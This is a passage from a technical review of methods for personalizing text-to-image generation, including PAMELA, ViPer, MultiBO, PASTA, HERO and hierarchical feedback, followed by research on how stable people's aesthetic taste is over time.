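The test with people involved six users whose ratings had helped train the predictor. Each of 18 prompts had nine images: one optimized for each of the six users, one for each population reward, and the unaltered original. Participants saw two images at a time and chose the one they preferred, without knowing how either was made. They made 7,650 comparisons in total. If each person had judged every pair once, the total would have been 3,888, so they presumably judged most pairs about twice.

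The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices and reported the results on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. An image rated $d$ points higher than another has this chance of being chosen:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The last column applies this formula to the reported ratings.

| How the image was made | Rating | Approximate win rate against the unaltered image |
|---|---|---|
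| Optimized for the person judging | 1065 | 57% |
| Optimized for another participant | 1038 | 53% |
| Unaltered | 1016 | – |
| Optimized with HPS | 959 | 42% |
| Optimized with Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

Both population rewards made the images worse. HPS had predicted new users' preferences almost as well as the PAMELA predictor, yet people preferred the original to the HPS image about 58% of the time. Two models can therefore rank existing pictures almost equally well and still produce very different results when used to guide a search.

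### How much of the gain was personal

Images optimized for the person judging them were rated 49 points above the originals. Images optimized for other participants were rated 22 points above the originals, so that much of the gain didn't depend on whose taste the search had used. The other 27 points, or 55% of the gain, came from optimizing for the judge's own taste. With a 27-point lead, people would choose an image optimized for them over one optimized for someone else about 54% of the time.

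The effect is small and uncertain. If all the comparisons came from the six users, about 1,060 of them were between an image made for the person judging and one made for another participant. If those choices were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. The fitted ratings also draw on indirect comparisons, but the choices were not independent, because they came from six people and 18 prompts. One or two people with unusual tastes could account for much of the difference.

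Some of the 27 points may reflect group preferences instead of individual ones, because the predictor also uses age, gender and other demographic details. When Maerten and colleagues optimized images for whole age groups, those for younger people had more saturated colours. Adding an image optimized only for each participant's demographic profile would show how much the participant's own ratings contributed.

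The study doesn't test learning from a few examples, because each of the six people already had an embedding trained on far more than a few ratings. To test that, the researchers would have to recruit new people, build each person's embedding from 15 ratings, and repeat the comparison.

ViPer's participants preferred their own images to other people's about 92% of the time, compared with 54% for PAMELA's. This gap doesn't show that ViPer learned taste far more accurately, because its images also varied more between users. ViPer could turn one prompt into a gloomy Gothic scene for one user and a pale, nearly empty one for another, whereas the PAMELA search made subtler changes. Larger stylistic differences give people more reason to prefer their own image and make someone else's more likely to put them off. A study comparing the two methods would need to use the same participants and prompts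 and vary the strength of personalization.

### Learning from past prompts

Both of these methods ask users for comments or ratings. *Draw Your Mind* (Kim, Ahn and Seo, 2025) instead uses prompts that a person has already written. Its method, DrUM, selects about a tenth of these prompts to represent the whole history, then combines them with the current prompt in a small network attached to the generator's text encoder.

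This network has ten cross-attention layers. The researchers trained it on captions from a public dataset to reproduce the text encoder's own output, so the training used neither images nor personal data. When a user enters a prompt, the network attends separately to that prompt and to the selected past prompts, with these weights:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,\text{softmax}(s_i) & \text{for the current prompt} \\[4pt] \alpha\,\dfrac{\text{softmax}(s_i)\,p_i}{\sum_j \text{softmax}(s_j)\,p_j} & \text{for past prompts} \end{cases}$$

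Here $s_i$ measures how well an item matches the network's query, and $p_i$ is how much the user liked a past item, if there is a rating. The setting $\alpha$ is the share of the total weight that goes to past items. It is 0.3 for ordinary prompt histories, so past prompts receive 30% of the weight however many there are. The frozen generator then uses the combined vectors in place of the ordinary prompt's vectors.

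Kim and colleagues report no human evaluation. They measured each image's CLIP similarity to the current prompt and to past prompts. With Stable Diffusion 3 on PIP, the dataset of people's own prompts, similarity rose from 12.8 to 15.9 for past prompts and from 22.6 to 25.1 for the current prompt.

The test used each person's two most recent prompts, which may have closely resembled earlier ones. This could explain why adding old prompts made images match the new prompt better. The results on film descriptions fit this explanation, as similarity to past items rose from 9.8 to 10.6 but similarity to the current description fell from 37.7 to 30.2.

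Similarity to past prompts is also a poor measure of taste, because adding a user's favourite subjects to an unrelated picture would raise the similarity. Kim and colleagues even present carrying subjects over from other prompts as a useful feature.

### Learning from one picture

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from a single picture the user likes. A vision-language model lists keywords for its artistic style, mood, theme and visual elements. The model rewrites the prompt to suit those keywords, usually adding two to four objects, and assigns each object a box in the picture.

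The method adds the keywords to the vectors for the whole prompt and for each object:

$$P = E(y) + \alpha\,\text{Proj}_\perp\big(E(k)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the text for the prompt or object and $k$ is the list of keywords. $\text{Proj}_\perp$ removes the part of the keyword vector that points in the same direction as the text vector. If the text is $(1, 0)$ and the keywords are $(0.6, 0.8)$, only $(0, 0.8)$ remains. The keywords can then add to the text without strengthening or cancelling what is already there. The generator computes cross-attention separately for each object's box and blends the results into one picture. Generating an image took about 180 seconds, compared with about 7 for the ordinary generator.

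More than 20 people compared the new method's images with those of six alternatives and chose the image that best captured the reference picture. They chose the new method 53.2% of the time and ViPer 15.8%. But they were judging resemblance to a picture, and ViPer had received keywords extracted by a model instead of a person's comments. The result therefore reflects how well the two methods use keywords, and is not evidence that one picture reveals more about taste than a set of comments.

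In another test, which came closer to measuring personal preference, participants chose between two pictures, then between images generated from each. In 89.1% of cases they preferred the images based on the picture they had chosen, compared with 68.3% when the system only rewrote the prompt. The test resembles asking people to choose between images made for them and images made for someone else, except that the alternatives were based on the picture they had rejected, not on another person's taste.

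However, the method deliberately carries over themes and objects as well as style. In one example, the keywords included "Mexican", and the hat in the prompt became a sombrero. Someone who picks a picture for what it shows will probably also pick new images that show similar things. A better test of taste would use two reference pictures of the same subject, then ask for images of something else.

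### Stated and inferred taste

ViPer relies on what people say about their taste, whereas PAT, PPD and PAMELA infer it from choices or ratings. Bai and colleagues criticize detailed comments as a burden on users, and Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that some people find their preferences hard to put into words. But the other methods can require much more feedback. The people in PAT's test had each made at least 61 recorded choices, and PAMELA's trained embeddings are typically based on hundreds of ratings. A user might prefer writing ten comments to making 60 choices, and nobody has compared the two approaches for the same amount of user time.

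A person's choice of images can have several explanations. Their comments can rule some of these out, but only if a model interprets the comments correctly. ViPer trained its model to interpret comments using examples that GPT-4 wrote for simulated users.

Salehi and colleagues checked how much of a simulated user's taste could be recovered from those comments. GPT-4 reconstructed lists of likes and dislikes from the comments, then tried to match each reconstruction to the right user out of five. It succeeded 92.4% of the time using only the likes and 45.8% using only the dislikes, compared with 20% for guessing. Dislikes were apparently harder to recover even though GPT-4 had written the comments itself, with the full list each time, and comments from real users may leave out more of their taste.

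Li and colleagues showed participants keywords that a model had extracted from their preferred pictures, and the participants accepted 80% to 85% of them as matching their preferences, depending on the category. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because a keyword can describe a picture well and seem like a plausible reason for choosing it without having influenced the choice. When the participants gave their own reasons, 21.4% of their answers were about theme, so a method that infers reasons from liked pictures has to separate a person's taste from the pictures' subject matter.

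ViPer and PAMELA differed in their generators, participants and strength of personalization, so ViPer's higher own-versus-others result doesn't show that stated taste works better. To compare the two approaches directly, researchers would ask the same people for both comments and choices, set the same time limit for each task, and use one generator for both. Participants would then judge images of subjects that appeared in neither task, including images made for other people. The researchers could wait a few days before showing the images to reduce the chance that participants simply recognize their own comments in them.

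## Studies of people steering a generator over several rounds

ViPer and PAMELA gather evidence about a person before making pictures for them. A system can also alternate between the two, showing a few pictures and using the person's reactions to make the next few. FABRIC works this way, but its published tests used only simulated users. When real people steer a generator, their reactions depend partly on what they are making that day.

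### Lasting taste and today's aim

Suppose someone who usually likes muted colours is designing an invitation to a child's birthday party. They will probably pick the brightest pictures on offer, because those suit a party. Their choices combine a lasting taste, which would also affect other pictures they ask for, with an aim that applies only to this one. In the linear taste model, the weights behind a user's choices in session $s$ become

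$$\lambda_{u,s} = \lambda_u + \delta_{u,s}$$

Here $\lambda_u$ is the lasting taste and $\delta_{u,s}$ is the adjustment for the day's aim. The choices in one session depend only on their sum, so collecting more choices in that session can't separate the two.

More sessions can help separate a user's lasting taste from their aim in any one session. Suppose the weight a user puts on brightness is the sum of a lasting part and a session part. Both vary around zero with a standard deviation of one, and the session parts are unrelated to each other. Even if a system learned the sum for one session exactly, its best guess of the lasting part would be half that sum, and half of the lasting part's original variance would remain. After five such sessions, only a sixth would remain. Ten choices in each of five sessions would therefore reveal more about lasting taste than any number of choices in a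 single session.

The distinction matters only if the system will reuse what it learns. To finish the invitation, it needs only the sum.

### Closing in on one picture

Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, deal entirely with today's aim. Their example is a woman who wants a picture of the street where she grew up. Prompts bring her close to it and then stop helping, but she can still recognize which of several new pictures is closer. Their method, MultiBO, relies on that ability. Each round has four steps:

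1. The system shows four images made from the same prompt.
2. The user picks the one closest to the picture they have in mind, or several if they seem equally close or each gets something different right.
3. A Gaussian process updates its estimate of how satisfied the user would be with other possible images.
4. The system uses that estimate to choose four new images.

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from a few observations, on the assumption that similar inputs give similar results. For every possible image, it estimates how satisfied the user would be and how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty is small for images similar to ones the user has already judged. Unlike a weighted sum, a Gaussian process can represent a preference for the middle of a range.

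To learn from the user's picks, the process needs a formula for how likely each answer is. If $f_j$ is the user's satisfaction with image $j$, the probability of picking the set $A$ out of $K$ images is

$$P(A \mid f) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{j\in A} f_j\big)}{\prod_{j=1}^{K}\big(1+e^{f_j}\big) - 1}$$

Subtracting one in the denominator excludes the case where the user picks no images. If satisfaction with all four images is zero, which is the process's starting estimate, the 15 possible answers are equally likely. One answer can therefore provide up to 3.9 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a choice between two images.

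The system then looks for the image with the highest expected improvement:

$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x) - f^*,\, 0)\big]$$

The number $f^*$ is the satisfaction with the best image so far. If one candidate is predicted to be as good as $f^*$, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its expected improvement is 0.04. If another is predicted to be half a point worse, but with a standard deviation of 1, its expected improvement is 0.20, so the system chooses the second. The method thus balances exploring unfamiliar images with exploiting what it has already learned.

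Choosing the best four images jointly would take too much computation, so MultiBO finds one promising candidate and spaces four points along the line between it and the current best. It then shifts each point at random, mostly in the directions that most affect predicted satisfaction. Users therefore see some images close to their favourite and others further away.

### Searching over warps

MultiBO searches over warps because fifty answers are too few to guide a search through the roughly 16,000 numbers that represent a half-finished image. A warp can shift, rotate, stretch or shear a picture, and nine control points let it bend parts of the picture smoothly. The method applies the warp to the queries, keys and values of the generator's self-attention during the first 20% of the denoising steps. The frozen generator, Stable Diffusion XL, then completes the picture, so the result isn't just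 a distorted copy.

These warps work well for moving a cabin to the left or making it smaller. They have no setting for muted colours, although colours and textures can change along with the layout. Rajagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted search space limits the changes the method can make. They also found that progress can stall when all four images seem equally good or equally bad.

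In the experiments, a person chose a target image and steered towards it for 50 rounds. The final images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.94 to their targets when users saw four images per round, but only 0.81 when they saw two, though those users also saw half as many images in total. Showing six images per round improved the results very little, and showing ten made them worse, probably because people chose less reliably.

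Rajagopalan and colleagues also replaced the person with a program that measured each image's CLIP similarity to the target. The program's final images had a similarity of 0.92, slightly lower than the person's. They conclude that people notice things that CLIP similarity doesn't capture. The difference is small enough that variation between runs could also explain it, but the person's images were also closer to the target on LPIPS.

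Thirty outside volunteers then compared the final images from eight methods with the target. They ranked the two closest first and second, and all the others counted as third. MultiBO's average rank was 1.31, compared with 2.36 for the next best method, which used LPIPS to make the choices. This is good evidence that the steering worked, although the paper doesn't report how many people did the steering. The volunteers judged resemblance to a target, so the result doesn't measure how well the images matched anyone's taste.

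### PASTA and its user types

MultiBO learns about each user from scratch, but a system that has already learned from other people's sessions can work with much less input from each user. In *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called PASTA that needs only five answers per session.

PASTA steers the generator by changing the prompt. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) notes that automatic prompt rewriting reduces the expertise users need but often overlooks how hard it is for them to express exactly what they want. PASTA's users type a short prompt and then show what they want by choosing among images. The agent proposes four expanded versions of the prompt, and the generator makes four images from each. The user sees the 16 images in four columns, without the expanded prompts,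 and picks a column. The agent then proposes four new expansions, and the process repeats for five turns.

About 100 paid raters completed more than 7,000 of these sessions with an early version of the agent. Nabati and colleagues trained a model of user types on these records and larger datasets of single choices, including Pick-a-Pic. Each type has its own small network that adjusts CLIP's image and text vectors before they are compared, so an image's score depends on the user type.

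No record states which type a user belongs to. The researchers therefore used expectation-maximization, which alternates between two calculations. It estimates how likely each record is to come from each type, then retrains each type's network on the records, weighted by those probabilities. The estimate for type $k$ is

$$P(k \mid \text{choices}) \propto \eta_k \prod_t P(\text{choice}_t \mid k)$$

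where $\eta_k$ is how common the type is. Suppose there are two equally common types, one that picks warm images 80% of the time and another that does so 20% of the time. After three warm choices, the probability that a user belongs to the warm type is already 98%.

Predictions improved as the researchers added types and levelled off at around 16. At that point, the model was about 70% accurate on the raters' data at predicting both which column a rater chose and which of two turns the rater preferred. Telling 16 types apart takes at least four bits, and five choices among four columns can supply up to ten, so a session is in principle long enough to identify a rater's type.

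The types seem to mix taste with subject matter. Nabati and colleagues displayed the favourite images of some types with labels such as "Animals" and "Food".

### How the agent chooses its expansions

At each turn, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that also accepts images, reads the session so far and writes 25 candidate expansions. They fall into five categories, such as rephrasing the prompt, adding detail or varying something specific like the breed of a dog. A smaller model then estimates how satisfied the user will be at the end of the session if the agent shows each candidate now. The value of a set of four is the average of the individual estimates:

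$$q(h,P) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{p\in P} f(h,p)$$

Here $h$ is the session history and $P$ is the set of expansions. There are 12,650 ways to choose four candidates from 25, but with this formula the system needs only 25 estimates. It picks the highest-valued candidates, with at most one from each category so that the columns differ.

Training rewards only the final turn, so the agent can benefit from showing images that reveal the user's preferences even when better images are available. For the tests with people, Nabati and colleagues trained a single Gemini model to imitate the whole procedure, which made it fast enough to use live.

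Raters judged whether each turn was better than the last. PASTA did best when trained on both real and simulated sessions. Training on real sessions alone also improved on untrained Gemini, but training on simulated sessions alone made the agent slightly worse. When raters compared final images directly, Nabati and colleagues report an 85% relative improvement over untrained Gemini. If this means that PASTA won 1.85 times as often as it lost, it won about 65% of the decided comparisons. When they switched the generator from Stable Diffusion XL to Flux.1 without retraining the agent, the improvement was 20%, or about 55% of decided comparisons under the same assumption.

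These results show that PASTA learned to write better expansions, but not that it adapted them to each person. A test in which the agent sometimes follows another user's choices would show whether it did.

PASTA also starts each session without any memory of the user. The raters who produced its training data completed about 70 sessions each on average. If the records identify the raters, researchers could test whether a rater's choices in earlier sessions help predict their choices on a new prompt.

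### Narrowing down one group of features at a time

People's attention also shifts within a session. A user might pick one image for its composition and another for its colours, despite disliking the second image's composition. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) describes APPO, a method that rewrites prompts based on the images a user selects. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* that selections made for different reasons confuse the language model that interprets them. Their alternative, hierarchical relevance feedback, replaces the model's interpretation with counting.

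The method describes images by 26 features in three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of features |
|---|---|
| Overall character | Art style, era, emotion |
| Structure and light | Layout, camera angle, colour palette, lighting |
| Fine detail | Saturation, brightness, contrast, texture |

In each round, the user marks eight images as liked or disliked. A vision-language model labels the images on the features of the current tier, choosing from a fixed list of values. On a test set of 150 images, its labels matched those of human experts 97% of the time.

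For features without a natural order, such as art style, the method calculates an odds ratio for each value:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{A\,D}{B\,C}$$

For watercolour, $A$ and $B$ count the liked and disliked watercolours, and $C$ and $D$ count the liked and disliked images in other styles. Each count starts at one to avoid division by zero. Suppose four of the eight images are watercolours, and the user likes three of them and one of the others. The odds ratio is then $(4\times4)/(2\times2) = 4$. A second round with the same result would raise it to 5.4. Rounds in which all the images or none of them are watercolours have no effect, because they can't show whether the style mattered.

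The method picks the style of each new image at random, with probabilities proportional to the styles' odds ratios. If the other 14 styles averaged an odds ratio of one, watercolour would have a 22% chance of being picked. Early rounds therefore vary widely, and later ones concentrate on what the user likes.

Sampling each feature separately also helps distinguish the features a user likes from those that happen to appear alongside them. If every watercolour in the first round happened to look old-fashioned, the user's likes would count towards both properties. Later rounds would probably include modern watercolours and old-fashioned photographs, which would help show which property the user likes. This works only for features on the list, which doesn't include film grain.

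Features with a natural order, such as brightness, need a different calculation because people may prefer the middle of the range. If someone likes medium brightness and dislikes both extremes, the average brightness of the liked and disliked images can be the same. The method finds the centre of the liked images and compares how far the liked and disliked images are from it. If the disliked ones are clearly further away, new images stay near that centre. Otherwise, brightness keeps varying over its whole range.

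The system works through the tiers in order. It locks a feature once the preferred value has stayed the same for four rounds, and a user can lock a whole tier by choosing an image that gets it right. From the start, the system fixes anything the prompt specifies. In one example, a user asked for a knight holding a rose in ruins. The system settled on a watercolour style by the fourth round and on a low camera angle and centred layout by the ninth. It reached the final picture in the twelfth.

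### Fifteen people and a limit of 15 rounds

Wang and colleagues tested the method with 15 participants. In one experiment, each participant steered towards ten target images, which stayed visible throughout. A session ended when the participant was satisfied or after 15 rounds.

| Version | Average rounds | CLIP similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| APPO | 13.9 | 0.83 |
| Hierarchical feedback | 11.2 | 0.86 |
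| Without tiers | 14.6 | 0.76 |
| Without memory of earlier rounds | 14.2 | 0.82 |

Removing the tiers did the most harm. Participants said that without them, they had to keep switching their attention between features to stop any from disappearing, which mixed up the signals. Some reached a satisfactory result only by giving up part of what they wanted.

The choice of targets probably favoured the method. The language model that wrote the descriptions behind them was told to specify style, palette, lighting, camera perspective and composition, all of which are on the method's list. The method would have had more trouble matching targets that depended on something not on the list.

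In another experiment, participants had no target image and followed their own preferences. They again needed fewer rounds than with APPO, and reported lower mental demand and less frustration. This is closer to ordinary use, but Wang and colleagues required participants to keep their preferences steady throughout each session because the method is designed for one fixed intention. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when someone sees an unexpected picture and changes their mind, which would be especially awkward after a tier has locked.

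### Changing the weights for one evaluator

MultiBO, PASTA and hierarchical feedback don't change the generator's weights while a user steers. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) updates them after every round, using one person's labels. It uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is now very old.

In most of the experiments, the evaluator looked at 64 images per round, marked each as good or bad, and chose the best of the good ones. Eight rounds gave 512 labels. The update begins by turning these labels into a finer score. A small network learns to represent images so that good ones lie closer to the best image than bad ones do. With $S$ for the similarity of two representations, the training loss is

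$$\max\big\{S(\text{best},\text{bad}) - S(\text{best},\text{good}) + 0.5,\; 0\big\}$$

HERO's published formula reverses the two similarities, which would be correct if they were distances. The loss reaches zero when the good image's similarity to the best image exceeds the bad image's by at least 0.5. Each image's reward $r$ is then its similarity to the best image, so the system can distinguish a nearly perfect picture from a barely acceptable one. In one test, this raised the success rate to 91%, from 78% when every good image had the same reward.

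Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator. If $z_t$ is the half-finished image at step $t$, the weights $\phi$ move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(z_{t-1}\mid z_t, c)\; r(z_0, c)\Big]$$

HERO's training makes the denoising steps that led to high-reward images more likely. It limits each update so that the generator doesn't change too much at once, and it uses low-rank adaptation to train only a small addition to the weights. The next round starts from noise close to the noise that produced the good images, with about half of the batch starting near the noise that produced the best one.

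Three evaluators each trained their own version for four prompts and judged the results:

| Task | Original prompt | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | DreamBooth on four chosen images | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 48% | 81% |
| Black cat inside a box | 42% | 37% | 45% | 75% |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 41% | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41% | 94% | 92% | 99.5% |

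On a harder task, drawing a normal hand, HERO succeeded 34% of the time after 1,152 labels. D3PO, an earlier method, needed about 5,000 labels to reach 33%.

Most of these tasks measure whether the generator follows the prompt. Hiranaka and colleagues classify only one of the four, the mountain task, as personalization, and a rewritten prompt did nearly as well on it without any labels. A population reward can also work against a specific request. Fine-tuning on PickScore lowered the success rate on the mountain task to 38%, possibly because people generally prefer landscapes without a window in the way.

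HERO offers some evidence that feedback can carry over to another prompt. One evaluator of the mountain task preferred green scenery and another preferred snow. When each used their trained model to generate a picture of a hiker on a hill, the examples showed that evaluator's preference. However, both prompts were about mountains, and the new pictures started from the saved noise, which could account for part of the resemblance. A preference for green or snowy scenery is also partly about the content of the picture.

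Transfer between prompts was better measured in a case involving safety. Training a generator on one prompt to reduce nudity raised the share of safe images on 14 other prompts from 57.5% to 87%. A preference that applies in the same way to many pictures can therefore carry over from one prompt to another, at least when the prompts are related.

### What each approach asks of the user

| Approach | Answers per session | Images viewed | Weights changed for the user | What carries over to the next prompt |
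|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBO | 50 picks from four images | 200 | No | Nothing, since the warp fits one picture |
| PASTA | 5 picks from four columns | 80 | No | Nothing about the user |
| Hierarchical feedback | About 90 likes and dislikes | About 90 | No | Nothing in the tests, though a system could keep the counts |
| HERO | 512 labels and 8 picks of the best image | 512 | Yes | The new weights and saved noise |

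PASTA requires the least from its user because its raters did much of the work in advance. The number of answers is only a rough guide to effort, since comparing 16 images takes longer than reacting to one. Users also have to wait. Hierarchical feedback took about 32 seconds to prepare each round, or six minutes over an average session. HERO's training alone took about two and a half minutes per round on the hand task.

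HERO's updates combine what a person wants from the current image with their lasting taste. If someone trained it on the birthday invitation and kept the new weights, their next landscape could come out too bright. Removing the added weights would also remove anything the system had learned about their taste.

Saving feedback as text has the same problem, although a user can read and correct it. *POET* (2025) describes a system that keeps a profile of each user's revised prompts and satisfaction ratings, and gives this profile to the language model that expands new prompts. The profile also summarizes patterns in the images, including composition and tone but also setting and people's ages. After several party invitations, it might list bright colours and children as things the user likes. Recording what each picture was for would help the language model decide whether to include either in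 a landscape.

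## Repeated measurements of whether a person's taste stays the same

A taste profile saved in March is useful in September only if the user's taste has stayed about the same. Suppose Ana picked foggy pictures over sunny ones in March, and a system gave fog a positive weight in her profile. In September, she picks the sunny ones. Her taste may not have changed, since people don't always answer the same question the same way. She may have come to like fog less, which would be preference drift. Or the system may have shown her so many foggy pictures that she is tired of them.

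Each explanation calls for a different response. If the answers are just noisy, the system should keep the old choices and average over more of them. If Ana's taste has drifted, the old choices are misleading. If the system's own pictures caused the change, the system should vary the pictures it shows.

Asking the same questions twice can't separate noise from drift, because both lower the correlation between the two sets of answers. A third session helps. Noise lowers the correlation by the same amount however long the gap, whereas drift lowers it more as the gap grows. A simple model for a gap of $g$ months is

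$$\rho(g) = R\,s^{g}$$

Here $R$ is the correlation if taste doesn't change, and $s$ is the fraction of that correlation that remains after each month. With $R = 0.8$ and $s = 0.95$, the correlation is 0.76 after one month and 0.43 after a year. Detecting whether a system's pictures change people's taste also requires a comparison group that answers the same questions without seeing them.

### The same pictures, twice

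In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, then to rate them all again a week later. The average correlation between a person's first and second ratings was 0.71 for the artworks and 0.80 for the faces.

*How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (Pugach, Leder and Graham, 2017) also reviews earlier studies that happened to measure consistency. The table also includes two of these, one on faces and one on rectangles of different proportions.

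| Pictures | People | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 faces | 95 women | One week | 0.80 |
| 100 abstract artworks | The same 95 women | One week | 0.71 |
| Faces | University students | One week | 0.74 |
| Rectangles | Nine adults | About five months | 0.6–0.7 |

Consistency is only a little lower after about five months than after one week. The studies used different pictures and people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the inconsistency is noise and that taste drifts slowly.

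Pugach and colleagues conclude the opposite, that consistency falls quickly over a few days. They asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank four sets of eight pictures (landscape paintings, landscape photographs, portrait paintings and portrait photographs), and to do it again two weeks later. The average rank correlation between the two sessions was only 0.27.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Pictures moved an average of 1.44 places between the two rankings, compared with 2.63 if people had ranked at random. With eight pictures, an average move of 1.44 places usually corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which is close to what the other studies found. The average move is therefore probably the safer measure. It was similar for portraits and landscapes, ranging from 1.35 to 1.53 places across the four sets.

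Consistency also varied with age:

| Age group | People | Average move in places |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 13 | 2.06 |
| 7–9 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 11–16 | 11 | 1.32 |
| 20–22 | 16 | 1.07 |
| 30 and over | 12 | 1.21 |
| Elderly (average age 74) | 15 | 1.69 |

These groups are small, and nobody was followed for more than two weeks, so the table can't show how a person's taste develops over a lifetime. It does suggest that a system would need more answers from a young child or an elderly user than from other users to reach the same confidence.

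Remembering earlier answers is unlikely to be the main reason people's taste appears consistent. Pugach and colleagues report that preferences for many types of picture are about as stable in people with Alzheimer's disease as in healthy people of the same age, although people with the disease remember pictures much less well.

The experiment also paired each painting with a photograph of the same person or place. Within one session, people's rankings of the portrait paintings and the matching photographs differed by about 2.4 places per picture, barely better than chance. For landscapes, the difference was about 1.9 places. The subjects someone liked in one medium therefore did little to predict which they would like in the other.

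### How much of liking is individual

Repeated ratings make it possible to divide the variation in liking into parts. Some pictures get higher ratings from everyone, which reflects shared taste. Some people like particular pictures more than others do, and do so both times, which reflects individual taste. Whatever doesn't repeat counts as error. Leder and colleagues estimated these parts for the half of their participants who rated by their own taste. (They asked the other half to guess what people in general would like.)

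| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared liking for a picture | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| One person's liking for a particular picture | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Giving high or low ratings in general | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Small differences between the sessions account for the rest. If we leave out error and how generously each person rates overall, individual taste makes up 74% of the remaining variation for abstract art and 36% for faces.

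Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, analysed ratings by more than 1,500 twins, who saw some pictures twice. Differences between individuals explained 69% of the variation for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. Those shares include differences in how highly people rate pictures overall, which don't help a system choose between two pictures. The researchers excluded anyone whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, so the remaining participants were more consistent than people in general.

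The twins' ratings also show that a person's background reveals little about their taste. Averaged over the three kinds of picture, the correlation between two people's ratings was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. A system using ratings from a user's identical twin would therefore have only a modest advantage over one using ratings from a stranger.

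These percentages depend on which pictures people rate. Leder and colleagues chose artworks that varied in appeal, because a set of equally appealing pictures would make taste look more individual. Of these categories, abstract art gives the closest measure of taste in the narrow sense, since it has no recognizable subject.

Some much higher consistency figures in this literature don't measure whether a person keeps preferring the same pictures. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.93 between two rounds of ratings, but it compares each person's average rating over all the pictures. The correlation therefore shows that people who gave higher ratings overall in the first round also tended to do so in the second.

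### The best any predictor could do

The figures from Leder and colleagues make it possible to estimate how many answers even a perfect model of someone's taste would get wrong because of noise. Suppose two sets of scores for the same pictures have a correlation of $\rho$ and follow a bell curve. The probability that they put a random pair of pictures in the same order is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

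A person's new ratings of abstract art correlate at 0.43 with the shared taste alone and at 0.73 with that person's ratings from a week earlier. They would correlate at 0.86 with a perfect measure of the person's lasting taste. For faces, the corresponding correlations are 0.71, 0.79 and 0.89.

| What the predictor knows | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste, exactly | 64% | 75% |
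| The person's own ratings from a week earlier | 76% | 79% |
| The person's lasting taste, exactly | 83% | 85% |

The last row is the ceiling on how well someone's answers can be predicted, because it assumes exact knowledge of their taste. It is higher than the row above because a person's earlier ratings contain noise. A good model can therefore predict someone's answers better than their previous answers do.

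Personalization could add at most about 19 percentage points of accuracy for abstract art and 10 for faces. PAMELA's predictor, which used 15 ratings from each new user, was two points more accurate than a population reward. PAMELA's pictures weren't abstract art, so the possible gain may have been smaller than 19 points, but it was probably much more than two.

PAT correctly predicted 77% of real users' choices, and some of the other 23% were probably unpredictable. The accuracy ceiling for Pick-a-Pic could be higher or lower than those in the table, because its users chose between two images from one prompt and could declare a tie. Calculating it would require asking the same users about the same pairs again.

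A system could learn a person's taste better than the ceiling suggests. If researchers asked each test question twice and averaged the ratings, the error variance would halve and the ceiling for abstract art would rise from 83% to about 87%. The error also includes any real change during the week, such as a passing mood, so a system that could detect the mood might score above the ceiling in the table.

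### What repeated exposure does

*Taste in Art* (Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2017) tested whether seeing some pictures can change how much people like others. After a lecture with images of histological stains, which are dyed slices of tissue seen under a microscope, one group gave higher ratings to certain kinds of abstract art. A lecture on art history raised ratings for all the art, and a lecture on the history of a town, with no pictures, raised none. If images in a lecture can have this effect, a generator that keeps producing one style could plausibly increase a user's liking for that style.

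Repetition doesn't always increase liking, though. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* contrasts two lines of research. In one, people first see pictures without judging them, and later tend to rate the familiar ones higher. In the other, people judge pictures one after another, and their ratings tend to fall with repetition. A user who marks batch after batch of similar images is closer to the second situation. *Familiarity and Novelty in Aesthetic Preference* found that people preferred new paintings to familiar ones overall, but the preference varied with the paintings' content and complexity.

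The measured effects are mostly small. In the twin data, repetition accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, people rated 20 paintings before and after comparing them in pairs. The average rating rose by 0.88 points, compared with an initial gap of about 6.5 points between the most and least popular paintings. The size of the change differed between artists, so some choices between paintings could have shifted, which wouldn't happen with a uniform rise. Pugach and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which exposure shifted preferences for faces and landscapes, but the shifts were gone after a week.

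None of these experiments lasted as long as someone might use an image generator. If a system shows Ana mostly foggy pictures and she comes to like fog more, her next choices will seem to confirm the profile. If she gets bored instead, they will seem to show that the profile was wrong. Including a few unpersonalized pictures in each batch would provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the profile, but it wouldn't show what Ana would have liked if she had never used the system.

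### Drift in image-generation research

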